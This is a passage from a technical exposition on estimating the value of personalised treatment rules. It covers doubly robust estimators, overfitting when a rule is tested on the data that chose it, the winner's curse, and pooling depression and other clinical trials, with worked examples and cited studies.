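Outside a trial, both models are usually wrong to some degree. The product formula gives a small bias when the errors are small, but 1 − e/ê is a relative error, and it can be very large when the propensity is small. In the clinic example, ten non-anxious patients (5%) received B, and six of them recovered. Suppose the analyst uses the 45% and 40% predictions from the trial and has the right propensities for anxious patients, but underestimates the 5%.

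| Propensity the analyst uses for B | Direct method | Inverse-propensity | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (correct) | 42.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 4% | 42.5% | 57.5% | 52.5% |
| 2% | 42.5% | 95% | 65% |
| 1% | 42.5% | 170% | 90% |

At 4%, combining the two models gives a more accurate estimate than using either alone. At 1%, the doubly robust estimate is 40 points too high, while the direct method, which ignores the propensities, is 7.5 points too low. A reader would notice that the 170% estimate is wrong but might not notice the error in the 90% estimate.

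Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, showed that this can happen with models that look good. They simulated a population with an average outcome of 210, about half of the outcomes missing, and four underlying variables that determined both the outcomes and which ones were missing. The analyst saw only distorted versions of those variables, so both models were wrong. Even so, the outcome model explained 81% of the variance in a typical sample, and each model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the correct model. In samples of 1,000, the root-mean-square error was 1.7 for the direct method, 12.1 for inverse-propensity weighting, and 157 for the doubly robust estimator. A few enormous weights account for much of the 157, but the doubly robust estimator also had the largest median error, 5.3 compared with 1.2 for the direct method. Kang and Schafer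 concluded that, at least in some settings, "two wrong models are not better than one".

Testa and colleagues, whose simulation repeats this design, propose a safeguard. The doubly robust estimate equals the direct estimate plus the inverse-propensity estimate, minus the weighted average of the matched patients' predictions. They limit the subtracted term so that the result can't fall far outside the range between the direct and inverse-propensity estimates. With both models wrong and 1,000 people, this cut the root-mean-square error from 77.6 to 2.2. The share of 95% intervals that contained the truth rose from 72% to 97%, but the intervals still averaged 43.5 points wide, about ten times as wide as when both models were right. The safeguard also does nothing when the two simpler estimates are far apart. It would leave the clinic's doubly robust estimate of 90% unchanged, because 90% already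 lies between the simpler estimates of 42.5% and 170%.

Zhang and colleagues instead estimate the propensities so that the weighted treatment groups match on selected characteristics, such as average age. That would have revealed the mistake in the clinic, where ten patients with weights of 100 represented 1,000 non-anxious patients when there were only 200. Matching also makes the errors in the propensities unrelated to the selected characteristics. If the outcome model's errors, suitably weighted, depend only on those characteristics, the bias disappears even if both models are wrong. In their simulations, the method helped most when both models were wrong and otherwise performed about as well as its competitors. But the analyst can't check directly whether the outcome model's errors have the required form, and matching on many characteristics can make the weights unstable.

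A developer with trial data can avoid much of this trouble by using the known propensities. In simulations by Testa and colleagues, the doubly robust intervals contained the true value 96% to 97% of the time when the propensity model was right and the outcome model was wrong.

### What double robustness doesn't cover

The doubly robust estimator protects against less than its name suggests. Both of its models use the same recorded characteristics, so neither can correct for an unrecorded cause of both treatment and outcome. Kang and Schafer call the assumption that no such cause exists the foundation of the method, and say it is unrealistic in many applications.

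Suppose nobody in the heart-transplant example had recorded which patients were in critical condition. The outcome model and the propensity model could then both match the records exactly, yet the direct method, weighting and the doubly robust estimator would all put mortality at 54% if everyone had a transplant and 43% if nobody did. The true figure is 50% either way. Agreement between the estimators is therefore not evidence against hidden confounding, whether the confounder is an unrecorded symptom or a clinician's unstated reason for an override.

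Poor overlap causes a different failure. Where nobody received the recommended treatment, there are no residuals to correct the model, so the estimate for those patients is the model's prediction. The confidence interval does not account for the missing data. In the clinic, with the correct propensities and the trial's predictions, the ten non-anxious patients on B have such large weights that the interval around 50% runs from 33% to 67%. If none of the non-anxious patients had received B, the estimate would be 40% and the interval would narrow to between 36% and 44%, which excludes the true value.

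Nordland and Holst deal with this by restricting the rule to "realistic" treatments, those with an estimated propensity above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 10%, the rule could no longer assign B to the clinic's non-anxious patients and would become "give everyone A". That rule is much easier to evaluate from the clinic's records, but its value is 45%, and the developer learns nothing about the original rule.

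### From surveys to treatment rules

The estimator began in survey sampling. Kang and Schafer trace it to Cassel, Särndal and Wretman (1976), who used weighted residuals from the people sampled to correct a regression model's predictions for the whole population. They knew the sampling probabilities from the survey's design, much as a trial's propensities are known from its randomisation. Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao (1994) independently proposed a more general version for regression with incomplete data.

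Murphy, van der Laan and Robins (2001) applied the doubly robust estimator to treatment rules that operate over several stages. Dudík, Langford and Li brought it to machine learning in 2011, with website recommendations and advertising among their main examples. More recently, it has been used to check AI systems that grade other AI systems. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a version in which a model predicts people's ratings, partly from a language model's ratings, and people's actual ratings are used to correct it.

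Analysts also search a set of candidate rules for the one with the highest average score. Athey and Wager (2019), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, proved that with two treatments and a large sample of n records, the chosen rule's value falls short of the best candidate's by at most an amount on the order of √(d/n), where d measures the complexity of the set of candidates. Earlier work had achieved this rate with inverse-propensity weighting when the propensities were known. Athey and Wager extended it to observational records where the analyst has to estimate them, still assuming that some source of variation in treatment, such as unconfounded choices, identifies the effects.

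Nordland and Holst's R package, polle, computes the doubly robust value of a given rule and its standard error, with cross-fitting, for one or more stages of treatment. They report that policytree, another R package, learns decision trees from doubly robust scores for a single stage, and that most methods in DynTxRegime also handle only one stage, without cross-fitting for evaluation. The Python package EconML offers doubly robust learning methods but, as far as they know, no cross-fitted evaluation of a rule. Stata's built-in command estimates average outcomes when everyone receives the same treatment, so it doesn't directly evaluate a personalised rule.

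Some software and papers use variants of the estimator that need their own standard errors. One variant self-normalises the weights, another blends the result with the direct method's, and a third fits the outcome model to minimise the variance of the final estimate. Rawat warns that each of these changes the per-patient score, so analysts can't reuse the formula above. They have to derive a new formula or resample whole patient records and recompute the estimate each time.

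## Testing a rule on data that helped to choose it

The guarantees in the previous two sections hold for a rule that someone fixed before looking at the outcomes. A developer derives a learned rule from patients' outcomes, and scoring it on the same patients usually makes it look better than it is.

Suppose two drugs both have a true remission rate of 50% for every kind of patient, and a trial randomises 400 people equally between them. A developer divides the patients into two age groups, with 100 patients on each drug in each group, and writes a rule that gives each group whichever drug did better. One drug will usually come out ahead by chance, so the rule's estimated value on these patients averages 52.8%, although any rule's true value here is 50%. With 20 groups of 20 patients, the estimate averages 58.8%, because chance differences between the drugs tend to be larger in smaller groups.

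A developer is more likely to choose a treatment whose patients happened to do well, so the chosen treatment's average outcome tends to be too high. Li and Brunskill (2026), in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*, prove that this bias remains even if the developer ranks treatments by a lower confidence bound instead of by their average outcomes.

The usual solution is sample splitting. The developer randomly divides the patients into two parts, learns the rule from one part, freezes it, and estimates its value on the other. The test patients were not used to choose the rule, so the proof that weighting is unbiased applies again. In the example, the test estimate averages 50% however many groups there are. Splitting leaves fewer patients for both learning and testing.

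The repair fails if the developer checks the test result, changes the model and tests again. In *Inference for the Effectiveness of Personalized Medicine with Software*, Kapelner, Bleich and colleagues (2014) call this data snooping and warn that it can invalidate confidence intervals and tests. It can also happen when researchers take their predictors from earlier papers that analysed the same data. Kapelner and colleagues did this in their own demonstration on a depression trial, and they admit that they can't tell how much it affected their results.

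### Evaluating a procedure or a rule

Cross-fitting uses the data more fully. With 900 patients and ten folds, the developer learns a rule from 810 patients, tests it on the other 90, and repeats this until every patient has been in the test group once. The estimate is the average of the ten results.

But those are results for ten different rules. Li and Imai show that the average is an unbiased estimate of the average value of the rules the learning procedure would produce from random training sets of 810 patients. It is not an estimate of the value of any one rule. Developers typically then learn an eleventh rule from all 900 patients and deploy that one, which leaves no patients to test it on. If the procedure produces similar rules whichever patients it learns from, the eleventh will probably perform like the others. But if its recommendations change a lot from one training set to the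 next, the average is a poor guide to how well the deployed rule will perform.

Cross-fitting is therefore suitable for comparing learning methods, but a clinic about to adopt a particular model needs that model tested on patients who were not in its training data. The cross-fitting in the previous section does estimate the value of one rule, because only the outcome and propensity models change between folds.

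### The winner's curse in predictions

Held-out patients don't help if the developer never uses their outcomes. Suppose ten drugs all have a true remission rate of 43% for every patient, and a model's predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The rule gives each patient the drug with the highest prediction. The largest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, or 7.7 points, so the direct method estimates the rule's value at 50.7%, although the true remission rate is still 43%. Statisticians call this overestimation the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's worth.

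Applying the model to 900 new patients gives 50.7% again, with a standard error of only 0.1 points, because the calculation still averages the highest predictions. About 90 of the new patients will have received the recommended drug, and on average 43% of those will have recovered. The doubly robust estimator also averages 43%, because these patients' outcomes fall 7.7 points short of their predictions and the correction removes the difference. Both estimates are much less precise than the model's figure. The 95% interval extends about ten points in each direction, as in the earlier ten-drug trial, so it wouldn't rule out the false figure of 50.7%.

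A second model, trained on separate patients, would solve the problem if its errors were independent of the first model's and averaged zero for every drug and kind of patient. In Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, the authors show why this is too much to hope for. The bias of the direct method is

E[m̂(X, π(X)) − m(X, π(X))],

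the evaluation model's average error on the treatments that the rule chooses. Two models of the same type tend to make the same mistakes, so the second can be too optimistic about just those treatments that the first one wrongly favoured.

Their example is a dose between 0 and 1. The benefit rises in proportion to the dose until just below the maximum, then drops to zero. Suppose the drop comes at 0.99 and investigators assign doses at random to an unlimited number of people. A straight line through the origin fits the results very well, with a typical error of about 6% of the peak benefit. But the line makes the maximum dose look best, predicting 99.5% of the peak benefit there when the true benefit is zero. Refitting the line to new data would give the same answer. More flexible models can avoid this mistake, but developers have to keep them from fitting noise, usually by pulling predictions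 towards a default where data are sparse. Bastani and colleagues prove that pulling predictions this way can also produce a large false gain.

The practice is common. Bastani and colleagues searched *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 for papers that estimated a model from data, used it to optimise decisions and reported the improvement. Of the 55 they found, 53 used predictions to evaluate the decisions, and 35 of those used the same model to choose the decisions and to evaluate them. Eleven held out data to check the model's predictions but didn't use it to evaluate the decisions. Sixteen of the 53 were about healthcare.

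Bastani and colleagues simulated the assignment of refugees to cities to see how large the false gains could be. The simulation matched the setting of a well-known study but was built so that no assignment could beat chance. The direct method still produced an estimated employment gain of about 60%. Published estimates for refugee matching range from 22% to 75%. The simulation doesn't prove that the published gains are false, and they say that the team behind the original study has since established gains without relying on predicted outcomes.

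### What the rule has to beat

An honest estimate of a rule's value still needs something to compare it with. In the two-drug trial from the first section, the rule that gives A to anxious patients and B to the rest has a value of 50%. Its gain depends on the alternative:

| Alternative | Remission | Rule's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random allocation | 42.5% | 7.5 points |
| Usual care in a clinic that gives A to 80% of anxious patients and 95% of others | 43.25% | 6.75 points |
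| Drug A for everyone | 45% | 5 points |

Only the last comparison measures what personalising adds. Of the 7.5 points gained over random allocation, 2.5 come from A being the better drug on average, and prescribing A to everybody would achieve the same 2.5. This distinction matters for any reported gain, including the one for the antidepressant-selection model discussed later.

Comparing the rule with usual care shows how much patients would gain if doctors adopted it, but the gain depends on the clinic. If doctors already gave each group its better drug 90% of the time, usual care would reach 48.5% and the rule would add only 1.5 points. A randomised trial alone can't supply the figure for usual care, because it assigns treatments by chance rather than clinical judgement.

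Li and Imai use another baseline, which gives each treatment to the same share of patients as the rule does but picks the patients at random. This baseline is useful when a treatment is scarce, but it can make a poor rule look good. For example, giving A to a fifth of the anxious patients and B to everyone else has a value of 42%, which is better than the 40.5% from giving A to the same number of patients at random but worse than giving everyone A.

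Showing that a treatment works better for some patients than for others also doesn't establish that personalising helps. If non-anxious patients had a 45% remission rate on B instead of 60%, A would be 20 points better for anxious patients and five points better for the rest, so everyone should get A.

### Software for measuring "improvement"

Kapelner and colleagues built the comparison into an R package called PTE, for Personalized Treatment Evaluator. They define improvement as the value of the personalised rule minus the value of a baseline, which can be random allocation or the better of the two drugs for everyone. The user supplies data from a two-arm randomised trial and the form of a model, which should be settled before anyone looks at the data. The package then works as follows:

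1. It fits the model to nine tenths of the patients and derives a rule from it.
2. Among the remaining tenth, it finds the "lucky" patients, whose treatment matched the rule, and averages their outcomes.
3. It subtracts the average for all the held-out patients (the random baseline) or for those on the drug that did better (the best-drug baseline), and combines the results over ten folds.
4. It draws 3,000 bootstrap samples, each made by picking patients from the trial at random with replacement, and repeats the whole procedure on each.

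The middle 95% of the bootstrap results form the confidence interval. When higher outcomes are better, the p-value is the share of all bootstrap results that fall below zero. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Personalized Medicine With Software*, Kapelner, Bleich and colleagues (2021) describe versions of the method for yes-or-no and survival outcomes, and stress that the findings apply only to patients like those in the trial.

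They tried the method on the trial of 154 depressed patients used earlier to compare lucky and unlucky patients. Personalising treatment lowered symptom scores by 0.84 points compared with random allocation (interval 0.44 to 2.66). Compared with giving everyone the better treatment, it lowered them by 0.77 points (interval from a 0.13-point increase to a 2.36-point reduction). Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence considers three points clinically important, so the gain was small even if it was real.

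There are also two reasons to doubt the estimates. The package averages the lucky patients without weights, which can mislead here because the trial assigned twice as many people to medication as to therapy. A bootstrap sample also contains some patients more than once, so copies of the same patient can end up in both the training and the test folds. This would restore some of the optimism that held-out folds are meant to remove. The first interval extends much further towards large benefits than towards small ones, which is consistent with this.

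### A test for the benefit of personalising

Li and Brunskill's test handles more than two treatments and compares the best personalised rule with the best single treatment, neither of which anyone knows in advance. The quantity they estimate is

ψ = max V(π) − max V(a),

where the first maximum is over a chosen class of rules and the second is over giving everyone the same treatment a.

They divide the data into six folds. They use three to learn a personalised rule and pick a single best treatment, two to fit the outcome and propensity models, and one for scoring. Each patient's score is the doubly robust score under the rule minus the one under the single treatment, so it is zero when the rule recommends that treatment. They rotate the folds until every patient has a score, then repeat the process over many random divisions of the data. The final standard error includes the variation between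 these divisions.

They applied the test to four datasets:

| Data | People | Estimated gain from personalising | Standard error | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US job training, partly artificial outcomes | 10,214 | $10.10 a week in wages | $2.77 | Yes |
| Nefazodone, psychotherapy or both for chronic depression | 647 | Not distinguishable from zero | – | No |
| Prompts to finish online courses | 199,517 | 0.18 percentage points in completion | 0.26 | No |
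| Choosing among ten jokes | 48,447 | 0.134 on a scale of 5 | 0.021 | Yes |

The job-training result is a check on the method, because Li and Brunskill had altered the wages of participants aged 18 and 19 to make the programme bad for them. In the depression trial, a rule learned in an earlier study gave everyone the combined treatment, which is consistent with the finding of no detectable benefit.

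Repeating the random division matters a great deal, because the result can depend on the split. When the depression data were split in half, 8% of the single splits tried showed a significant benefit, probably a false one. In the job-training data, 11% of single splits missed the benefit. A developer who reports only one split could reach either conclusion by luck, or by trying several splits and keeping the best.

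The test's protection against false positives assumes that one treatment is better on average than all the others. The ten equally good drugs from the earlier example violate this assumption. So does a treatment that helps women exactly as much as it harms men, when personalising would be especially valuable. A negative result applies only to the class of rules the analyst tried. Because the test uses cross-fitting, a positive result supports personalising but doesn't validate any particular rule.

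### Choosing a rule that the test data can confirm

A rule may be better than the alternative and still fail a fair test, because too few test patients received the treatments it recommends. In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) account for this when they choose the rule. They look for rules with the best trade-off between the expected gain and the expected z-score, which is the gain divided by its standard error.

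These rules usually give each patient a set of treatment probabilities instead of a single treatment. The method starts from the trial's probabilities and shifts them towards treatments that the model predicts will work better, but shifts them less where large weights would add a lot of noise. It can use the test patients' characteristics, but not their treatments or outcomes, so the final weighted estimate is still unbiased.

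Bastani and colleagues used data from a trial that randomised about 680,000 US pharmacy customers among 22 text messages encouraging flu vaccination and a control group. They trained a model on 474,667 people and tested on 203,429. The model predicted that sending each person the most promising message would raise the vaccination rate by 20%. The increase estimated from the held-out outcomes was 3.5%, which was not significant because only about 4.5% of the test group had received the message that the rule would choose. A rule that left the message partly to chance for about half the people achieved a similar increase, which was significant at the 95% level. A more cautious rule, which left the message partly to chance for everyone, achieved half that increase, significant at the 99% level.

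The rules were compared with the trial's own random allocation, which left some people without a message, whereas all the rules messaged almost everyone. Some of the 3.5% may therefore come from messaging more people, and the result doesn't show that personalised messages beat the best single one. Bastani and colleagues describe the two rules by their scores on the test group, which suggests that they chose the rules after seeing those scores. They themselves advise choosing one rule before the test, to avoid the problem of testing many. In their refugee simulations, where they knew the true gains, the method found no significant gain when none was possible and confirmed small real gains that the ordinary approach missed.

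## Pooling trials that compared different treatments

Developers pool trials to get more patients and more treatments. Most trials are only large enough to detect a treatment's average effect. *Methods for Integrating Trials and Non-Experimental Data to Examine Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (Brantner, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) cites a rule of thumb that testing whether a characteristic changes that effect takes four times as many patients.

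Randomisation within each trial doesn't make the pool randomised, because the trials may have recruited in different countries, admitted different kinds of patient and measured recovery differently. If patients in one trial recover more often, and that trial also gave one drug to a larger share of its patients than the other trials did, trial membership is a confounder because it is related to both treatment and outcome.

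### Two equally good drugs

Suppose drugs A and B work equally well. Two trials of 400 patients each compare them. Trial 1 assigns three quarters of its patients to A, and trial 2 assigns three quarters to B. The remission rate on either drug is 60% in trial 1 and 30% in trial 2.

| | Remission on A | Remission on B |
|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | 180 of 300 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Trial 2 | 30 of 100 (30%) | 90 of 300 (30%) |
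| Both trials pooled | 210 of 400 (52.5%) | 150 of 400 (37.5%) |

Each trial correctly shows no difference. In the pooled data, A looks 15 points better because three quarters of the patients on A came from the trial with the higher recovery rate.

Weighting removes this false gap if it uses the propensities from each patient's own trial. The chance of receiving A was 0.75 in trial 1 and 0.25 in trial 2, so the estimate for giving everyone A is (180/0.75 + 30/0.25)/800 = 45%, and the estimate for giving everyone B is (60/0.25 + 90/0.75)/800 = 45%. An analyst who ignores trial membership would instead use a propensity of 0.5, because 400 of the 800 patients received A. Every matched patient would then have a weight of 2, and the estimates would still be 52.5% for A and 37.5% for B.

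The doubly robust estimator can't correct for confounding by trial if both of its models ignore the trial, for the same reason that it can't correct for an unrecorded confounder. Suppose B were really five points better in both trials. A would still lead in the pool, by 52.5% to 42.5%, so a model trained without trial membership would recommend A, the worse drug, to everyone. A test on held-out patients from the same pool that used the pooled propensity would also favor A, because the same confounding affects those patients.

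Adjusting for recorded characteristics can solve the problem if those characteristics explain why the trials differ. Suppose trial 1's patients recovered more often only because their depression was milder, and both trials recorded severity. An analyst who estimates propensities separately for each level of severity will then get the right answer without using trial membership. Trial membership is needed only to account for differences that the recorded characteristics don't explain.

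### Estimators for several logging processes

Machine-learning researchers study a similar problem when several versions of a system have produced logs, and their best-known result favours the pooled propensity. Kallus, Saito and Uehara (2020), in *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies*, define it as

ē(a|x) = Σ (nₖ/n) eₖ(a|x),

where logging process k supplied nₖ of the n records and had propensities eₖ. They prove that a doubly robust estimator using ē and an accurate outcome model has the lowest possible variance in large samples. For a rule that assigns one treatment to each patient, n times that variance is Var(m) + E[σ²/ē], which is the earlier variance formula without the term for the outcome model's errors. Knowing which process produced a record doesn't improve on this.

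Their proof assumes that every logging process drew from the same population and that outcomes depended only on the characteristics and the treatment. These assumptions are reasonable when a website splits its visitors at random between two recommenders, but they are false for the two trials, where the pooled propensity preserves the false gap. If both trials had a 45% remission rate, the pooled propensity would be valid and more precise. The standard error for the value of A would be 2.8 points, compared with 3.5 using trial-specific propensities. Analysts who use trial-specific propensities accept that loss of precision to protect against differences between trials.

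Another estimator, which Kallus and colleagues credit to Agarwal and colleagues (2017), calculates a value from each log and gives more weight to the more precise values. It does even worse here, estimating about 51.5% for A and 34% for B, a false gap of 17.5 points, because trial 1 gives the more precise estimate for A and trial 2 the more precise one for B. Averaging the difference between A and B within each trial would give zero whatever the weights.

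*Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation* (Huh and Seo, 2026) improves the pooled-propensity estimator without using an outcome model. It adds a correction that averages zero, built from the logging propensities and chosen to cancel as much noise as possible. Huh and Seo compared the new estimator with three earlier weighting estimators in 92 settings across four classification datasets. It had the lower error in all 276 comparisons when the propensities were known, and in 262 when they had to be estimated. They drew all the logs for each test from a single pool of cases, so the shared-population assumption held by construction. The correction would not remove the 15-point gap in the two-trial example, because it averages zero.

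*Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) allows outcomes to differ between, for example, hospitals. Its method groups similar hospitals, weights the records within the target hospital's group, and uses an outcome model for whatever is particular to the target. It can then estimate the value of a treatment that the target has never used, as long as others in the group have used it. The estimate's bias is the outcome model's average error across the group minus its error at the target. The bias disappears if the two errors are the same, but the target's records can't be used to check this for a treatment that is new there. The experiments used recommendation data and grouped the sources by average outcome. Grouping hospitals this way could mislead, because a hospital's average outcome also depends on which treatments it gave.

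### When each trial tested only one of the drugs

Trial-specific propensities work in the example because each trial used both drugs. If trial 1 had given A to all 400 of its patients and trial 2 had given B to all 400 of its patients, remission would be 60% on A and 30% on B. We would see these figures if A were 30 points better, but also if the drugs were equal and trial 1 had patients who recover more easily. Neither weighting nor more patients could separate the two explanations, because the propensity of B in trial 1 would be zero.

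To compare the drugs, the analyst has to assume that patients with the same recorded characteristics would fare alike in either trial on the same treatment. Brantner, Nguyen and colleagues call this unconfounded study membership and write it, for two treatments, as

{Y(0), Y(1)} ⊥ S | X,

meaning that the potential outcomes are unrelated to the trial S among patients with the same characteristics X. It resembles ordinary unconfoundedness, but randomising patients within trials does nothing to justify it. If it holds, the analyst can treat the pool as one large study, provided that each kind of patient had some chance of receiving each treatment somewhere in it.

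*Distributional Treatment Effect Transportability across Heterogeneous Sites* (2025) calls this assumption restrictive when sites record different variables, use different measurement scales, report outcomes differently or differ in ways that nobody recorded. Where two trials share a treatment, analysts can partly check the assumption by comparing similar patients who received that treatment. In the original example, 60% of trial 1's patients recovered on A but only 30% of trial 2's did, so the assumption would fail unless recorded characteristics explained the difference. Analysts can't make this check when each trial tested only one drug and the drugs were different. It is therefore worth asking how much any model built from pooled trials depends on the assumption, including the antidepressant-selection model in the next section, which drew on 9,042 patients.

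### What a shared comparator adds

A treatment that appears in both trials allows a weaker assumption. Suppose that each trial compares its drug with placebo:

| | Remission on the drug | Remission on placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 (drug A) | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Trial 2 (drug B) | 40% | 25% | 15 points |

Comparing the drug groups directly makes A look 20 points better. But the placebo patients also did 20 points better in trial 1, and each drug beat its own placebo group by 15 points, so the indirect comparison shows no difference. Network meta-analysis extends this reasoning to many trials and treatments. *A causal inference approach to network meta-analysis* (2015) explains that the technique can estimate the difference between two treatments that no trial has compared directly, but that under some conditions its results can be misleading regardless of the estimation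 method.

The analyst no longer has to assume that similar patients would have the same remission rate in both trials, only that the difference between drug and placebo would be the same. *Towards causally interpretable meta-analysis* (Dahabreh, Petito and colleagues, 2019) uses this weaker condition to estimate treatment effects in a target population outside the trials.

For a treatment rule, the weaker condition gives a gain over the comparator instead of a value. If c is the comparator and τ(a, x) is the average difference between treatment a and c for patients with characteristics x, then

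V(π) − V(c) = E[τ(π(X), X)],

averaged over the target population. This is enough to rank two rules. To predict the actual remission rate under either rule, the analyst also needs to know how the target patients fare on the comparator.

The weaker condition still depends on the scale of measurement. In the table, both drugs add 15 percentage points to the placebo remission rate, but A multiplies that rate by 1.33 and B by 1.6. If the ratio, rather than the difference, carries over between trials, B would have achieved 72% remission in trial 1, against 60% for A. If the odds ratio carries over, B would have achieved 62%. Without a trial of A against B, we cannot tell from these data which scale is right.

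The comparator also has to be the same treatment in both trials. Placebo patients may get weekly visits in one trial and monthly visits in another, and an active drug may be given at different doses. *Developing a multivariable prediction model to support personalized selection* (Driessen, Efthimiou and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to pool trials of antidepressant medication and four psychotherapies for depression. The plan leaves out control groups because including them may change the relative effects of the active treatments, so the trials have to connect through the active treatments.

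Driessen and colleagues also require transitivity, meaning that trials of different comparisons must not differ in characteristics that change treatment effects. They describe this as the possibility of a "mega-trial" in which every patient would be eligible for every treatment. A trial of patients who had not responded to B would not meet this requirement, since nobody would randomise them to B again.

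Analysts can test some of the assumptions behind pooling. If several trials compared the same two treatments, their estimates of the difference between those treatments should agree for patients with the same characteristics. Dahabreh and colleagues point out that disagreement counts against the assumptions but agreement can't prove them. In a network of trials, analysts can also compare direct and indirect estimates of the same difference, but not for two treatments that no trial compared directly.

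### Scales and missing variables

Pooling trials requires putting their data on patients and outcomes in the same terms. Driessen and colleagues plan to convert depression scores to the Beck Depression Inventory-II using published formulas, and to exclude trials whose scales they can't convert. They will also recode variables such as marital status into common categories, which can lose detail.

Outcomes measured in the same unit may still not be comparable across trials. *Meta-analysis of individualized treatment rules via sign-coherency* (Cheng, Huling and Chen, 2022) gives the example of medical costs in the United States, where Medicare generally pays less than private insurers for the same procedure. A rule that appears to save money could just favour whichever treatment was more common among Medicare patients.

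Some trials never measured a variable that others did. Driessen and colleagues plan to fill these gaps by multiple imputation, which predicts the missing values several times from the other data. Their methods will account for which trial each patient was in. The accuracy of the imputed values depends on whether the variable relates to the others in the same way in trials that didn't measure it as in trials that did. Other trials have each patient's outcome but not each patient's characteristics. *Don't Disregard the Data for Lack of a Likelihood* (2026) describes a way to include these trials, using the overall distribution of characteristics in each trial and any treatment effects it reported for subgroups.

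### Whose outcomes the value describes

The 45% in the two-trial example is the value for a population drawn equally from the two trials, and the mixture is equal only because the trials were the same size. For a clinic whose patients resemble those in trial 1, the value would be 60%.

Conventional meta-analysis gives more weight to trials with more precise results, whether or not their patients resemble the ones the reader cares about. Dahabreh and colleagues illustrate the problem with 11 trials of ACE inhibitors, a class of blood-pressure drug, for chronic kidney disease. Only 6% of the participants were African American, and seven of the trials had none. Kidney disease tends to have different causes in African American patients, and their blood pressure generally responds better to other drugs. An average over the 11 trials would therefore be a poor guide to the drugs' effect in African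 American patients.

They recommend choosing the target population first and collecting the characteristics of a random sample from it. The analyst doesn't need treatments or outcomes from that sample. The analyst then gives trial patients more weight if their characteristics are more common in the target population than in the trials. In the clinic from the first section, 80% of patients are anxious, compared with half in the trials, so each anxious trial patient would count 1.6 times and each of the others 0.4 times. *Rejoinder* (2021) covers the same task for a fixed treatment rule, and *Efficient Estimation Under Data Fusion* (2021) shows how to learn about characteristics from one set of sources and outcomes from another.

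Pooled trials can cover a population that none of them covers alone. If one trial enrolled people with mild hypertension and another enrolled people with severe hypertension, together they can inform treatment at a clinic that sees both, as long as each trial's effects apply to the clinic's patients with the same severity.

Sometimes nobody knows which population the rule will serve. Carranza and Athey (2024), in *Robust Offline Policy Learning with Observational Data from Multiple Sources*, calculate doubly robust scores separately within each source, average them, and combine the averages using weights that describe a possible population. For each set of weights, they measure how far a rule falls short of the best available rule for that population, and they choose the rule whose largest shortfall is smallest. This guards against a rule that does well on the pooled data but badly at one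 of the contributing hospitals. Their main guarantee covers populations that are mixtures of the sources, and it weakens as the real population departs from such mixtures.

### Learning a rule from several trials

Brantner, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Methods That Combine Multiple Randomized Trials*, tested ways to estimate individual treatment effects from several trials of the same two treatments. They mostly simulated ten trials of 500 patients each, varying how much the effects differed between trials. Pooling the data without recording which trial each patient was in did worst, and its errors grew fastest as the trials became less alike. Two approaches did well. One added each patient's trial to the patient characteristics, and the other fitted a separate model in each trial and combined the models' predictions with a random forest.

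However, analysing each trial separately did about as well as the best methods of combining them. With 30 trials, one of the leading methods stopped detecting differences between the trials. The simulations also scored the methods on patients in the trials. A patient in a clinic belongs to none of those trials, so a model that uses trial membership needs a further assumption to recommend a treatment.

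The same researchers then combined four trials of the antidepressants duloxetine and vortioxetine, with a total of 1,847 patients. They removed the placebo groups and treated all doses of vortioxetine as one treatment. On average, duloxetine reduced symptoms by about 2.5 points more than vortioxetine (standard error 0.49). But with the method that had done best in the ten-trial simulations, the 95% interval for the difference between the drugs included zero for every patient. The pooled data therefore supported choosing duloxetine for the average patient but gave little basis for personalising the choice.

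Several methods fall between one pooled rule and a separate rule for each site. Cheng and colleagues learn a rule for each site but penalise the rules if a characteristic, such as higher blood pressure, favours treatment at one site and counts against it at another. In simulations, this did better than a pooled rule or separate rules when the sites were moderately different. A pooled rule is suitable when sites are nearly identical, and separate rules when they differ a great deal.

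Driessen and colleagues plan to estimate effects within each trial before combining them, so that patients are compared only with others in the same trial. They will test the model by leaving out one trial at a time. This is a harder test than holding out random patients, because the model can't have learned anything specific to the missing trial. But each test covers only the treatments that the missing trial compared. They also plan to compare patients who received the recommended treatment with those who didn't, a comparison with the weaknesses described earlier for "lucky" and "unlucky" patients.

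### EMBARC and iSPOT-D

*Integrative Learning of Individualized Treatment Rules from Multiple Studies* (Bian, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses trials that have one treatment in common. The analysis included patients from two depression trials, 203 from EMBARC, which compared sertraline with placebo, and 337 from iSPOT-D, which compared sertraline with venlafaxine.

Their method learns one rule for each trial, with a penalty whenever the two rules disagree about whether a patient should get sertraline. The more thorough of its two versions applies the penalty to patients from both trials. Cross-validation sets the size of the penalty, which should shrink towards zero if the other trial is unhelpful. The reasoning is that if sertraline beats venlafaxine for some kind of patient, it is more likely to beat placebo for them too, though both drugs could be worse than placebo. In simulations,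 Bian and colleagues found that the method helped when the shared treatment was the best or worst of the three, but could do slightly worse than separate learning when the shared treatment ranked second.

In the simulations, adding 100 patients from a similar trial to the 100 already available usually gave more accurate estimates of a rule's value and benefit. But 200 patients from the trial being studied gave better estimates than 100 from each. When the trials were very different, cross-validation failed to turn off borrowing between them. The borrowing raised the typical error in the estimated value from 0.142 to 0.162 in one trial but reduced it from 0.283 to 0.229 in the other.

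For the real trials, treatment rules were learned on half the patients and tested on the other half, and this was repeated 100 times. The outcome was improvement on the Hamilton depression scale.

| Treatment rule | EMBARC | iSPOT-D |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo for everyone | 6.83 | – |
| Venlafaxine for everyone | – | 11.49 |
| Sertraline for everyone | 7.67 | 12.41 |
| Personalised, learned from one trial | 7.73 | 12.49 |
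| Personalised, learned from both trials | 7.73 | 12.52 |

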